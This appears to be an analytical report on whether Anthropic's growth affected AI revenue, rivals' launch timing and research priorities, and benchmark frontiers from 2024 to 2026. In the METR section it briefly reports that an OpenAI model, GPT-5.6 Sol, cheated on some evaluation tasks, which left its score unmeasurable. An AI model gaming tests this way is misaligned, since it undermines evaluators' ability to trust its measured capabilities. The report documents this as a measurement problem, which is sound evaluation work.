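These figures leave out the rest of the industry, so sales that Anthropic won from Google, for example, would appear in them as market growth. You and Bye cite an estimate by Exponential View, a research newsletter, that all generative AI was earning about $175 billion a year in June 2026.

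OpenAI's run rate more than doubled over the same nine months, so Anthropic's gain in share doesn't mean that customers left OpenAI. If the market had stayed at $38 billion, the same gain in share would have been worth only $10 billion. Most of the $38 billion therefore reflects Anthropic's larger share of new spending.

### What customers would have bought without Claude

The decomposition takes the size of the market as given, but Claude may have changed it. If everyone who brought Anthropic new revenue in 2026 would have bought no AI without Claude, then without Claude OpenAI would still have $70 billion and the market would be $62 billion smaller. If they would all have bought the same amount from OpenAI instead, the market would be the same size and OpenAI would have $132 billion. The figures in the table are consistent with both cases.

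The diversion ratio separates new revenue from revenue taken from rivals. It is the proportion of a product's sales that would go to a rival if the product were unavailable. The next table shows what different ratios would mean if Anthropic had stayed at $9 billion and OpenAI had received all the diverted sales. The last column converts OpenAI's lost revenue into months of growth at 3.4-fold a year.

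| Diversion ratio | OpenAI's run rate | Both companies | Growth OpenAI lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $70 billion | $79 billion | None |
| 25% | $86 billion | $95 billion | 2 months |
| 50% | $101 billion | $110 billion | 3.6 months |
| 100% | $132 billion | $141 billion | 6.2 months |

These are delays in revenue. OpenAI's models would probably be delayed less, because investors already fund so much of its research.

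The diversion ratio also leaves out prices, and competition from Claude can reduce what OpenAI earns from customers who never leave. OpenAI cut prices aggressively in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Lower prices reduce the revenue from each existing customer but can also attract new ones, so they could either raise or lower research budgets.

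### How readily customers switch

Payment records show that many businesses buy from both Anthropic and OpenAI. Ramp, a corporate card provider, tracks what American businesses spend on AI. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that 44.8 percent of Ramp's businesses paid Anthropic in October 2026, 40.6 percent paid OpenAI, and 56.8 percent paid for AI of any kind. At least 28.6 percent must therefore have paid both (44.8 + 40.6 − 56.8), which is nearly two-thirds of Anthropic's customers in the sample.

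Many businesses added Claude without dropping OpenAI, perhaps because they use each for different work. A business that already pays both companies can easily move work from one to the other, since it doesn't need to sign a new contract.

Anthropic first passed OpenAI in Ramp's count of business customers in April, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). But customer counts are a poor guide to revenue. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, explains that Ramp counts any payment during the month, so a single subscription counts as much as a million-dollar bill. Kharazian finds that 1 percent of businesses provide 80 percent of OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue.

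Businesses that use Ramp may not be typical of Anthropic's customers. Their spending on Anthropic's models rose only 0.5 percent in October, while Anthropic's revenue run rate rose about 14 percent. Large companies, foreign customers and purchases billed through cloud providers might explain the gap.

Tracking rivals' sales when a new Claude model appears would give better evidence on diversion. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, did this with daily data from January to April 2025 from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can use many companies' models. After Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet clearly fell, but use of competing models from OpenAI, DeepSeek or Meta did not obviously change, so the new model had mainly replaced Anthropic's old one.

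Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, by contrast, quickly became more popular than the models Fradkin compared it with, without any of them losing users at the same time. Gemini 2.5 Pro also spread quickly without obvious losses for its rivals. Claude 3.7 remained more popular than Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it cost more than twice as much per unit of input text and scored 60.4 percent on a coding test, against Gemini's 72.9 percent. Some customers evidently didn't regard the two as interchangeable.

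This is evidence against a high diversion ratio, but only for a small and unusual part of the market. OpenRouter handled about $200,000 of sales a day by the end of the study, mostly from programming tools and apps for chatting with fictional characters. Fradkin also had to assume that the launches didn't draw people to OpenRouter itself. And a comparison over a few weeks wouldn't show whether people who moved from Claude 3.5 to 3.7 would have moved to a rival if Anthropic had stopped improving its models.

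The companies' results for 2026 point more towards switching. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose by about $6.8 billion in the second quarter and $5.4 billion in the third, while OpenAI's rose by about $1 billion and then $3.3 billion. Their combined increase was similar in both quarters, but OpenAI's share of it rose from about an eighth to nearly two-fifths. New spending may therefore have gone to whichever company had the more attractive products.

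Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames Anthropic's weaker third quarter on the relative quality of its models. Users disliked several versions of Claude Opus, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. Astra came out on 4 September, so it can explain only part of OpenAI's recovery that quarter. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* also credits OpenAI's business products. Two quarters of data are too few to distinguish customers switching between the companies from seasonal changes or growth that each company would have had anyway.

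Surveys are less informative about switching than payment records. Benaich describes a 2026 survey by the consulting firm McKinsey in which nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one business function. That shows how widely businesses use AI, but not which supplier they would have chosen without Claude. Market-share surveys run by an investor in one of the companies also need care, because the investor benefits if customers think that company is ahead.

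### New demand or demand that rivals were about to serve

The best evidence that Claude created demand is that the market grew faster as Anthropic grew. Anthropic and OpenAI's combined run rate tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025 and then grew 3.5-fold in about seven months of 2026. Taking revenue from rivals can't by itself make the total grow faster. You and Bye suggest that the arrival of useful coding agents in late 2025 caused the latest jump. OpenAI saw a similar jump after it released ChatGPT, from $28 million of revenue in 2022 to a run rate of $1 billion in 2023.

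Anthropic also reached customers that OpenAI had trouble reaching. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that the company's contract with Microsoft's cloud service had held it back, and that Anthropic's success had shown the value of selling through other cloud providers. *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元* (杨, 2026) relays these remarks from a Wall Street Journal report. Without Claude, some businesses might have waited for OpenAI's models to become available through their usual provider, though others might have chosen Google's.

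The other interpretation is that better AI created the demand and Anthropic was the first to serve it well. OpenAI's sales to businesses doubled in the third quarter of 2026 as it put more resources into Codex, its coding product. A rival growing that fast could probably have served many of Claude's customers before long. This evidence is weaker if OpenAI improved Codex because Claude had shown how much businesses would pay for coding tools.

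The two readings differ mainly over how long customers would have waited. Suppose rivals would have made all of Anthropic's sales, but six months later. Anthropic earned $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. With the delay, rivals would have earned only what Anthropic did in the nine months to March, about $8 billion, leaving the industry with $25 billion less revenue by the end of September. A three-month delay would have reduced revenue by about $15 billion. Because sales were growing so fast, even a short lead in coding could have brought a lot of money into AI sooner, although cloud providers would have kept some of it.

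Rivals also needed chips to serve those customers. Google was already rationing Gemini in 2026, so it could have taken on many of Claude's users only if it also got some of Anthropic's chips. If a rival missed a sale because Anthropic had the necessary chips, adding a delay for lost chips to a delay for lost revenue would partly count the same loss twice.

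## How rivals reacted to Claude launches

OpenAI put much more effort into coding tools and business products in 2026, and some of that effort may have been an induced response to Claude. A response is induced if Anthropic's products lead a rival to move a launch date, shift staff or computing power, or begin work that it would otherwise have begun later or never.

These responses affect the frontier differently. Moving up a launch date doesn't speed up the model's development, but adding researchers and chips can speed up work on the next one. New projects could have an even larger effect, but their results may take a year or longer to appear.

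Evidence about a rival's reasons varies in quality. From strongest to weakest, the main kinds are:

1. Internal documents and speeches to staff. Managers use these to get things done, although at companies that leak this much they may also expect reporters to see them.
2. Executives' public statements. Executives know the reasons, but they are also talking to customers and investors, and few like to admit that they are following a competitor.
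3. Similar products. A rival's engineers may have copied a Claude tool, or both companies may have taken the idea from somewhere else.
4. Closeness in time. Commentators point to this most often, but launches often fall close together by chance.

### How often launches coincide by chance

Suppose a rival releases something notable every 30 days on average, at times unrelated to Anthropic's plans. The day of a Claude launch and the seven days on either side make a 15-day window, so the expected number of rival releases in it is 15/30, or 0.5. If releases occur independently and at a constant rate, the chance of at least one in the window is 1 − e^(−0.5), or 39 percent. With two such rivals, the chance of at least one release rises to 63 percent.

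The result depends on what counts as notable. The table repeats the calculation for companies that release more or less often.

| Average time between a rival's releases | One rival | Two rivals | Three rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 22% | 39% | 53% |
| 30 days | 39% | 63% | 78% |
| 15 days | 63% | 86% | 95% |

The top row applies if only flagship models are counted, and the bottom row if smaller models, apps and new features are counted as well, which makes a coincidence almost certain. Regular timetables also make coincidences more likely. If a rival released something exactly every 30 days, the 15-day window would catch a release half the time.

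A better test would compare the week after each Claude launch with other weeks. If two rivals each release something every 30 days, there is a 41 percent chance that at least one will do so on the launch day or in the following seven days. If responses to Claude raised this to 60 percent, a standard statistical test would need about 50 launches, more than Anthropic has made since 2024, to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

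Some clusters are too tight to be likely under this model. The CODEW's *AI Watch* (2026) lists new models from four companies within 72 hours in September 2026: Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 from Anthropic, GPT-6 Astra from OpenAI, Gemini 3.8 Flash from Google and Muse Spark 1.3 from Meta. If four companies each released one model at a random time in a 30-day month, all four releases would fall within 72 hours in about one month in 270. People noticed this cluster because it was unusual, so the figure exaggerates how surprising it is. Still, the companies may well watch one another's dates. They may also have had the same reasons to choose that week, such as the end of the summer holidays.

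Even when a rival's launch close to a Claude launch isn't a coincidence, it usually shows only a small response. Nobody can train a frontier model in a few days, so a rival that releases one within a week of a Claude launch had nearly finished it already. If Claude led a rival to start a new model, that model would appear many months later, when nobody would connect the two launches.

### Claude 3 and Claude Code

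The table gives the main launches that people have discussed as possible responses to Claude.

| Claude release | Date | Rival release | Date | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 | 4 March 2024 | OpenAI's GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 70 days |
| Claude Code | 24 February 2025 | OpenAI's Codex CLI | 16 April 2025 | 51 days |
| Claude Code | 24 February 2025 | Google's Gemini CLI | 25 June 2025 | 121 days |
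| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | Minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 7 days |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | 8 days |

The gaps are shorter in 2026, but that would have happened even without any response to Claude, because companies now release models more often.

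Claude 3 is the weakest case of a rival reacting to a Claude launch. OpenAI released its next major model ten weeks later, a gap too long to suggest a rushed launch and probably too short to build a new model in response. OpenAI was also already under pressure from Google, which had released its largest Gemini model and announced another in February 2024, before Claude 3 appeared.

The case that rivals were responding to Anthropic is stronger for Claude Code, which lets Claude read, edit and run code from a programmer's command line. OpenAI and Google released similar tools within about four months. Such a tool is a fairly small program that passes instructions to an existing model, so a few engineers could have built one in the 51 days between Claude Code's launch and OpenAI's.

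Others had built coding tools on language models before Anthropic did. OpenAI trained a coding model called Codex in 2021, and Aider, an open-source program, has let people edit code with language models from the command line since 2023. The Information reported that competition from Anthropic had led OpenAI to put more effort into its programming tools, including features for code editors and for larger software tasks. Anthropic may therefore have influenced how much OpenAI invested in coding more than whether it worked on coding at all.

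### The "code red" of December 2025

OpenAI's best-documented reaction to a competitor was mainly to Google. On 1 December 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. According to Oreskovic (2025), this was the highest of the company's three alert levels, and the threat was Google's newest Gemini model. Goldman (2025) reports in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* that the model, Gemini 3, had come out two weeks earlier, and that Gemini had reached 650 million monthly users in October. Tom's Hardware also mentioned Claude Opus 4.5, released in late November, but called Google the biggest threat.

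Altman moved resources to ChatGPT, calling for a "surge" to improve it and telling staff to delay other work, including advertising and autonomous AI agents, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). A week later, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, said part of the purpose was to improve the models faster in a few chosen areas. He also described code reds as a standard way for companies to sharpen their focus, according to Nolan's *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap says ‘code red’ will force the company to focus* (2025).

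A quick launch can look like a response even when the work was already done. Altman wrote in the memo that a new reasoning model would come out the following week and that it beat Gemini 3 in OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI had largely finished the model before the alert, so the alert could have changed the launch date but not the research behind the model.

OpenAI would probably have declared the code red even if Anthropic had stayed small. OpenAI and Google were competing well before Anthropic's growth, and Google declared its own code red after OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, later said that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line". Executives rarely estimate how much later a product would have arrived if a rival had not released one first, and Pichai's estimate supports replaceability.

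Google and Anthropic put pressure on different parts of OpenAI's business. After Gemini 3, Altman wanted to make ChatGPT faster, more reliable and more personal, even if that meant delaying work on agents. Anthropic's strength was in coding agents. Competition from Google alone might have kept OpenAI working just as hard but left it further behind in agents.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex

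On 5 February 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released new models within minutes of each other (Oxford e-Research Centre, 2026). If OpenAI launches one notable product a month, always on a working day, it has about a 5 percent chance of picking the same day as Anthropic. One company may well have timed its launch to match the other's, but coincidence is also possible.

OpenAI hadn't built GPT-5.3-Codex in response to Opus 4.6. *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) calls it OpenAI's first model to be "instrumental in creating itself", so OpenAI's staff must have had working versions before the launch. It also isn't clear that competition made the launch earlier. A company with a finished model can rush it out to beat a competitor or hold it back for a few days to spoil the competitor's announcement.

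OpenAI had launched a desktop app for Codex, its coding agent, three days before Anthropic released Opus 4.6. *OpenAI launches Codex app to bring its coding models* (Nolan, 2026) describes growing competition with Claude Code, which was by then almost a year old. OpenAI also advertised the Codex app instead of ChatGPT during the Super Bowl that month. Companies usually plan such advertisements well in advance, so OpenAI had probably decided to promote coding before it knew how Opus 4.6 would perform.

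When Fortune (2026) asked Sottiaux, who leads Codex, whether the code red had changed how his team worked, he dismissed the idea. He said the team was very small, was "firing on all cylinders", and had turned down a lot of other work from the beginning. Altman's order to delay agents may therefore have spared Codex. A team leader has little reason to credit a rival or an emergency memo for the team's output, but a small team may well have been working as hard as it could already.

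### OpenAI's turn towards coding and business customers

OpenAI began shifting resources towards coding in March 2026. Fidji Simo, who ran its applications business, told a company-wide meeting that Anthropic's recent gains should be a "wake-up call" and that OpenAI must not let "side quests" distract it. Altman and the chief research officer, Mark Chen, were choosing which lower-priority work to cut, according to Quartz's *OpenAI's top executives are shifting focus toward coding and enterprise*, which relayed a Wall Street Journal report. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly ditches its "side quests" strategy to focus on coding tools* calls the change a direct response to Anthropic's growing dominance among business customers.

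This is the strongest evidence that any rival responded to Claude, because a senior executive named Anthropic when explaining a change of priorities to the staff who had to carry it out. An internal memo from April is further evidence. In it, Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, wrote that Anthropic's focus on coding "gave them an early wedge", although she expected OpenAI to win in the end because of its greater computing capacity.

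The change also freed computing power for a new model. OpenAI closed Sora, its video generator. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told the Associated Press that the decision was "a little heartbreaking" but that the company had to make sure its upcoming model had enough compute. *OpenAI focuses on business users amid competition with rival Anthropic* (O'Brien, 2026) reports her remarks and Dresser's memo. By August, OpenAI was also winding down its Atlas browser and a partnership with Disney, and had combined the product and computing teams for Codex and ChatGPT, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset*.

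OpenAI had reasons besides competition from Anthropic to focus on business customers, and some of the change was already under way. Friar said business customers had provided about 20 percent of revenue in 2024 and 40 percent by April 2026. In December, Lightcap had already said OpenAI lacked products such as coding assistants that connect closely to a company's own systems, and that it was investing in AI for longer and more complex business tasks. About 95 percent of ChatGPT's more than 900 million weekly users paid nothing, so OpenAI needed business customers to help cover its computing costs.

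OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, explained the end of Sora without mentioning Anthropic. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded around September 2026, he said OpenAI was short of compute and the field was moving quickly, so it had to concentrate on projects that supported one another. But when the interviewer suggested that ChatGPT's popularity had distracted OpenAI from business customers, Brockman granted some truth to the view that OpenAI had been late to the "agentic moment".

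The executives' explanations are compatible. A shortage of chips forced OpenAI to drop something, and Claude's success helped persuade it to favour coding over video. If Anthropic had stayed small, OpenAI would probably still have cut some projects, but it might have done so later and given less of the freed compute to coding agents.

Altman told TIME in August that OpenAI had fallen behind where it wanted to be in its choice of products and "specifically on pretraining in research". Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of building a language model, so a company trying to catch up there is trying to improve its models as well as how it sells them. However, Altman didn't blame the gap on competition from Anthropic, and Google's progress would also have given OpenAI a reason to close it.

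Competition didn't always push OpenAI to go faster. ThePrint's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is slowing down* reports that Altman put AI safety above momentum in an interview he gave while Anthropic was ahead on reported revenue.

### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and offered it only to selected customers, because it seemed better than human experts at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. O'Brien described OpenAI's upcoming model, code-named Spud, as part of its answer to Mythos. OpenAI released Spud as GPT-5.5 on 23 April, one week after Claude Opus 4.7, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026).

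Neither Opus 4.7 nor Mythos prompted OpenAI to start Spud. On the day Opus 4.7 came out, O'Brien reported that Spud already had a code name and that Friar expected to release it soon. OpenAI had already closed Sora to free compute for Spud. Mythos could have affected Spud's launch date or how OpenAI presented it, but Mythos appeared too late to account for most of the training.

Spud may still be a response to Anthropic's earlier success. If competition from Claude Code was one reason OpenAI closed Sora, and the freed compute went to Spud, then Claude Code indirectly helped Spud. Dates alone would wrongly suggest a link with Opus 4.7.

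Mythos also showed rivals that a general-purpose model could be this good at cybersecurity. That knowledge is a kind of spillover, because developers are more likely to invest in a skill once they know someone has achieved it. By November, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* had a separate section on the models' cybersecurity capabilities. But a model that gets better at writing software will probably get better at finding flaws in it too, so OpenAI could have reached similar results without trying to match Mythos.

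### Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026, during a price war. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models*, reports that Anthropic set the price 20 percent below that of OpenAI's two-month-old GPT-6 Astra. Eight days later, OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, advertising better results at lower cost. Each company was reacting to the other's prices, so OpenAI's launches were not just a response to Anthropic's.

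OpenAI's launch date looks deliberate. It announced the models on 17 November, the day Anthropic priced its shares for its stock-market debut. Lellouche (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra et Sol*, points out that OpenAI openly compared Astra with Fable 5.2 and wonders whether the company was trying to unsettle Anthropic. OpenAI could have made that comparison in the eight days between the launches, since it only had to run tests or copy published scores.

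GPT-6.2 Astra was probably running before Fable 5.2 came out. 凤凰网's *OpenAI、Claude新旗舰同日曝光* (2026), published on 2 November, describes a Codex user's bill in which the model had handled 19.8 percent of the usage. The report relies on leaks and wrongly expected Anthropic's new models to be numbered 5.5, so it isn't wholly reliable. But OpenAI did launch a model with the leaked name about two weeks later. The report also says that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had retaken first place a few days earlier, so OpenAI had more than one competitor to respond to.

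### Commentators' estimates

People on AI safety forums have tried to quantify competitive pressure since at least 2023. That year, one critic of Anthropic guessed that over about nine months, the company's existence had led rivals to release two significant features they otherwise wouldn't have, and had brought powerful AI three to five months closer. The critic reasoned that only OpenAI and Anthropic had released models at that level, so without Anthropic, OpenAI could have stayed with ChatGPT for longer, and then with a GPT-4 that had fewer features. Each impressive release also attracted more investment and pushed everyone else to find something new, so the critic expected the effect to grow.

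The guess depended mainly on the belief that OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4 earlier because of Anthropic. Brockman's account suggests that any such effect was on release dates. He told Stratechery that GPT-4 had finished training around August 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November. He said OpenAI released ChatGPT with an older model partly to test the systems it would need to serve GPT-4, which it released to the public in March 2023. Brockman was speaking four years later and may have made the reasons sound more orderly than they were. But if GPT-4 had finished training by August 2022, competition after that can't have sped up its training.

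Another participant in the 2023 discussion similarly objected that releasing a product some months early doesn't bring transformative AI forward by the same number of months. The participant argued that research would have continued even if ChatGPT had been released later, and that the leading companies already had enough money to work at close to full speed. They agreed that competition from Anthropic had some effect but thought it would be small in a field with many companies. The critic replied that an early release could have an even larger effect on later progress, because it brought money, staff and demand for chips into AI sooner.

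Their disagreement is partly about what determines investment. If investors respond to how capable the best public model is, GPT-4 would have attracted them in March 2023 with or without ChatGPT. If investment instead follows the first burst of excitement after a fixed delay, an earlier ChatGPT meant earlier spending. Both participants were also considering whether Anthropic should exist at all, so their estimates don't directly apply to its growth after 2024.

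In the 2024 debate over Claude 3, one commentator argued that if OpenAI released its next model three months sooner, it would have to take the time from pretraining, later training, safety testing or product development. OpenAI couldn't cut much training if it wanted to beat Claude 3, so it would more likely cut testing or product work. Competition would then lead to a less carefully tested model without producing new capabilities sooner.

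This commentator thought that Claude 3 was too close to existing models to change OpenAI's plans, and that any technical ideas rivals learned from it might bring progress forward by three months at most. But the commentator expected that a much better Anthropic model would lead OpenAI to put more of its future staff and chips into capabilities, and listed Sora among the projects that could lose them. OpenAI did take compute from Sora two years later, after Anthropic had gained a clear lead with businesses that used coding agents.

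A later commentator thought Anthropic was speeding up AI "at least a little", though not by much. Only a few companies are at the frontier, so one more still gives OpenAI a reason to launch sooner and with less care. But the others would be racing one another anyway, and Anthropic seemed to have revealed little of its research on reasoning models before OpenAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek published theirs. The same commentator thought Anthropic's founding, and Amodei's earlier work at OpenAI, had probably sped up AI significantly. The two views are consistent if each extra competitor matters less than the one before.

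### Earlier launches and faster research

Rivals had almost finished most of the models they launched close to Claude releases, so those launches show at most that Claude changed release dates. The reallocation at OpenAI in 2026 is better evidence of faster research, but nobody outside the company knows how much time it saved.

Suppose OpenAI was using 20 percent of its compute to train a new model in 90 days, and closing other products freed another 5 percent. With a quarter more compute, the same training would take 72 days, or 18 fewer. If the extra chips arrived halfway through, it would save only nine days. The saving would be smaller still if the work couldn't easily spread across more chips, or if researchers were waiting for experimental results. A lasting change of priorities could save more time, because it would also speed up the experiments behind later models.

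Even a speed-up at OpenAI doesn't necessarily advance the frontier. Suppose Claude reaches some level of coding skill in March, and OpenAI reaches it in June instead of August because it responded to Claude. The capability first exists in March either way. OpenAI's response moves the frontier only if the two months it saved help it reach a later capability before anyone else. The command-line tools that followed Claude Code look like catching up, although they may have helped OpenAI and Google earn money and learn what programmers wanted.

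GPT-6 Astra is a better candidate for a response that advanced the frontier. It came out in September 2026, about six months after Simo's speech, so the change of priorities had time to affect it. Brockman's description of the model is consistent with such an effect, but also shows that much of the model had other causes. It was OpenAI's first model trained on more than 100,000 chips, and a company has to arrange a cluster of that size long in advance. He considered its ability to operate a computer perhaps its most important advance, and said OpenAI had wanted since November 2015 to build an AI that could do this, more than five years before Anthropic existed.

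## What capability records show with and without Anthropic

Public test results show how far ahead Claude has been. A leave-one-out frontier tracks the best scores over time with every Claude model removed, which shows when another developer first matched each score that Claude reached first. Anthropic's lead at that score is the time between Claude reaching it and the other developer matching it. If nobody else has matched the score yet, we know only that the lead is longer than the time since Claude reached it.

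### Epoch AI's capability index

The fullest record is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single score. The scale has no natural unit, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In its data to 1 September 2026, Claude models set a new overall high score three times.

| Claude model | Release date | Score | First rival to match it | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
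| Claude 3 Opus | 29 February 2024 | 126.5 | GPT-4 Turbo, 9 April 2024 | 40 days |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 130.0 | OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, 12 September 2024 | 84 days |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 162.5 | None by 1 September 2026 | More than 84 days |

Epoch AI dates Claude 3 Opus four days before its public launch. Altogether, Claude held the record for 208 of the 1,267 days between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and the end of the data, about a sixth of the time.

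Fable 5's lead has since ended. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) puts those two models roughly level at the top of the index. GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, so Fable 5's lead over its rivals lasted at most 161 days. If OpenAI's earlier GPT-6 Astra had already matched it on 4 September, the lead lasted only 87 days.

These leads look smaller when measured in points rather than days. Fable 5 beat the previous record, set by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, by 0.8 points. The frontier has been rising by about 14 points a year, so that margin equals about three weeks of progress. The margin is also well within the measurement error. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval runs from 159.3 to 165.8 for Fable 5 and from 159.0 to 164.9 for GPT-5.5 Pro. With errors this large, several equally good developers would each hold the record some of the time by luck.

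The margin also depends on which products one compares. GPT-5.5 Pro costs more than the ordinary GPT-5.5 and uses more computing power on each question. Fable 5 beat the ordinary version by 3.8 points, which is worth about 14 weeks.

Removing Claude hardly changes the long-run trend. OpenAI set ten of the 13 records between September 2024 and June 2026, Google set two, and Anthropic set one. Refitting Epoch AI's trend line without Fable 5 lowers the slope from 14.2 to 14.0 points a year. The frontier looks very different without OpenAI, because other developers took between six weeks and seven months to match its ten records. They matched Google's two within 16 and 23 days.

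Anthropic has mattered more as OpenAI's closest competitor. Claude models were the first from any other company to match each of OpenAI's last four records. Without both companies, the best score by 1 September 2026 would be 157.3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot reached in July with Kimi K3. OpenAI had passed that score on 5 March with GPT-5.4 Pro, and 180 days later only Anthropic had matched GPT-5.4 Pro's score. Google's Gemini 4 models, released after the data ends, may have closed that gap.

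### METR's task-length measurements

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures how long a task a model can complete. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, that the model is expected to complete half the time. The 80 percent horizon is the length it is expected to complete 80 percent of the time. METR calculates both from a single curve fitted to each model's results on software tasks.

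Claude looks stronger on this measure. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's figures as they stood in October 2026:

| Model | Release | 50 percent horizon | 80 percent horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes |
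| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours |

OpenAI passed Opus 4.5 within 17 days. Opus 4.6 then doubled OpenAI's figure, which, according to the newsletter Understanding AI, did a lot to create the impression that progress was accelerating. No rival with a reliable result has matched Opus 4.6 on the 50 percent measure, but Gemini 3.1 Pro passed it on the 80 percent measure in two weeks.

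The lead at 50 percent has no known end, mainly because METR could no longer produce reliable figures for the newest models. The last rival with a usable figure, GPT-5.4, came out 28 days after Opus 4.6, so the data show only that the lead lasted at least four weeks. METR has no horizon for GPT-5.5. It tested the next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some tasks. Its horizon is 11.3 hours if METR counts those runs as failures, 71 hours if it excludes them, and more than 270 hours if it counts them as successes. METR doesn't consider any of these a sound measurement. If 71 hours were right, OpenAI would have passed Opus 4.6 after about five months.

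Mythos Preview may have had the longest lead of any Claude model. METR estimates that time horizons double about every 129 days. At that rate, going from Gemini 3.1 Pro's 6.4 hours to Mythos Preview's 17.4 takes about six months, and closing the gap between their 80 percent horizons takes about four and a half. But the confidence interval for Mythos Preview runs from 8.5 to 55 hours, because only five of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. Rivals may also have had better models they hadn't released. In a report covering February and March 2026, METR judged that companies' best internal models probably already had horizons of 16 hours or more.

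Statisticians have questioned the time horizons. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The relationship between horizon and difficulty is more regular above 30 minutes, so this matters less for comparing the models in the table. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent, but that a systematic error in those times could change individual horizons by a factor of 2.3. Such an error would shift every model's horizon in the same direction, so it would affect the stated hours more than the order in which models reached them.

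In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) accept that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

### The Remote Labor Index and ARC-AGI-3

Claude has a clear lead on two newer tests, but only in the last few weeks of this record. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents freelance projects that people were paid to do, and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), reports a score of 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2 at high effort. GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 both scored about 21 percent. Without Fable 5.2, the best score in the announcement's table would be about half as high, and removing Opus 5.5 as well would not lower it further.

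OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra eight days later, so the table compares Anthropic's newest model with a rival's outgoing one. The known lead is therefore at least eight days, and a rough extrapolation suggests a longer one. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 percent. Reaching GPT-6 Astra's score took about ten months, or one doubling every three and a half months. With another doubling at that rate, a rival would match Fable 5.2 in mid-December, about five weeks after Fable 5.2 launched. However, two scores are weak evidence of a trend, and a percentage can't keep doubling for long.

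ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out unfamiliar environments that people can solve. Frontier models scored under 1 percent when the test appeared in March 2026. In his reviews of the November models, Mowshowitz reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent on the standard setup and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent. But GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. Claude still leads on the standard setup, but if the adapted setup counts, its lead lasted only eight days.

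The standard setup allows a fairer comparison between models because each works under the same conditions. The adapted setup is better evidence of what GPT-6.2 Astra can do at all, which matters more for determining when a capability first existed. Nobody knows what Fable 5.2 would score with a setup built for it.

### Two biases in the comparison

A leave-one-out frontier keeps rivals' actual dates, which biases it in two directions. It understates Anthropic's effect because those dates already reflect pressure and ideas from Anthropic, as with OpenAI's turn towards coding. It also overstates the effect because, if Anthropic had stayed small, rivals might have had more chips and staff and matched Claude's scores sooner.

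Neither bias depends on Claude leading. No Claude model held the overall record on Epoch AI's index for the 21 months between September 2024 and June 2026, so the measured lead was zero. Any effect Anthropic had on the index's frontier in that period came through its influence on rivals.

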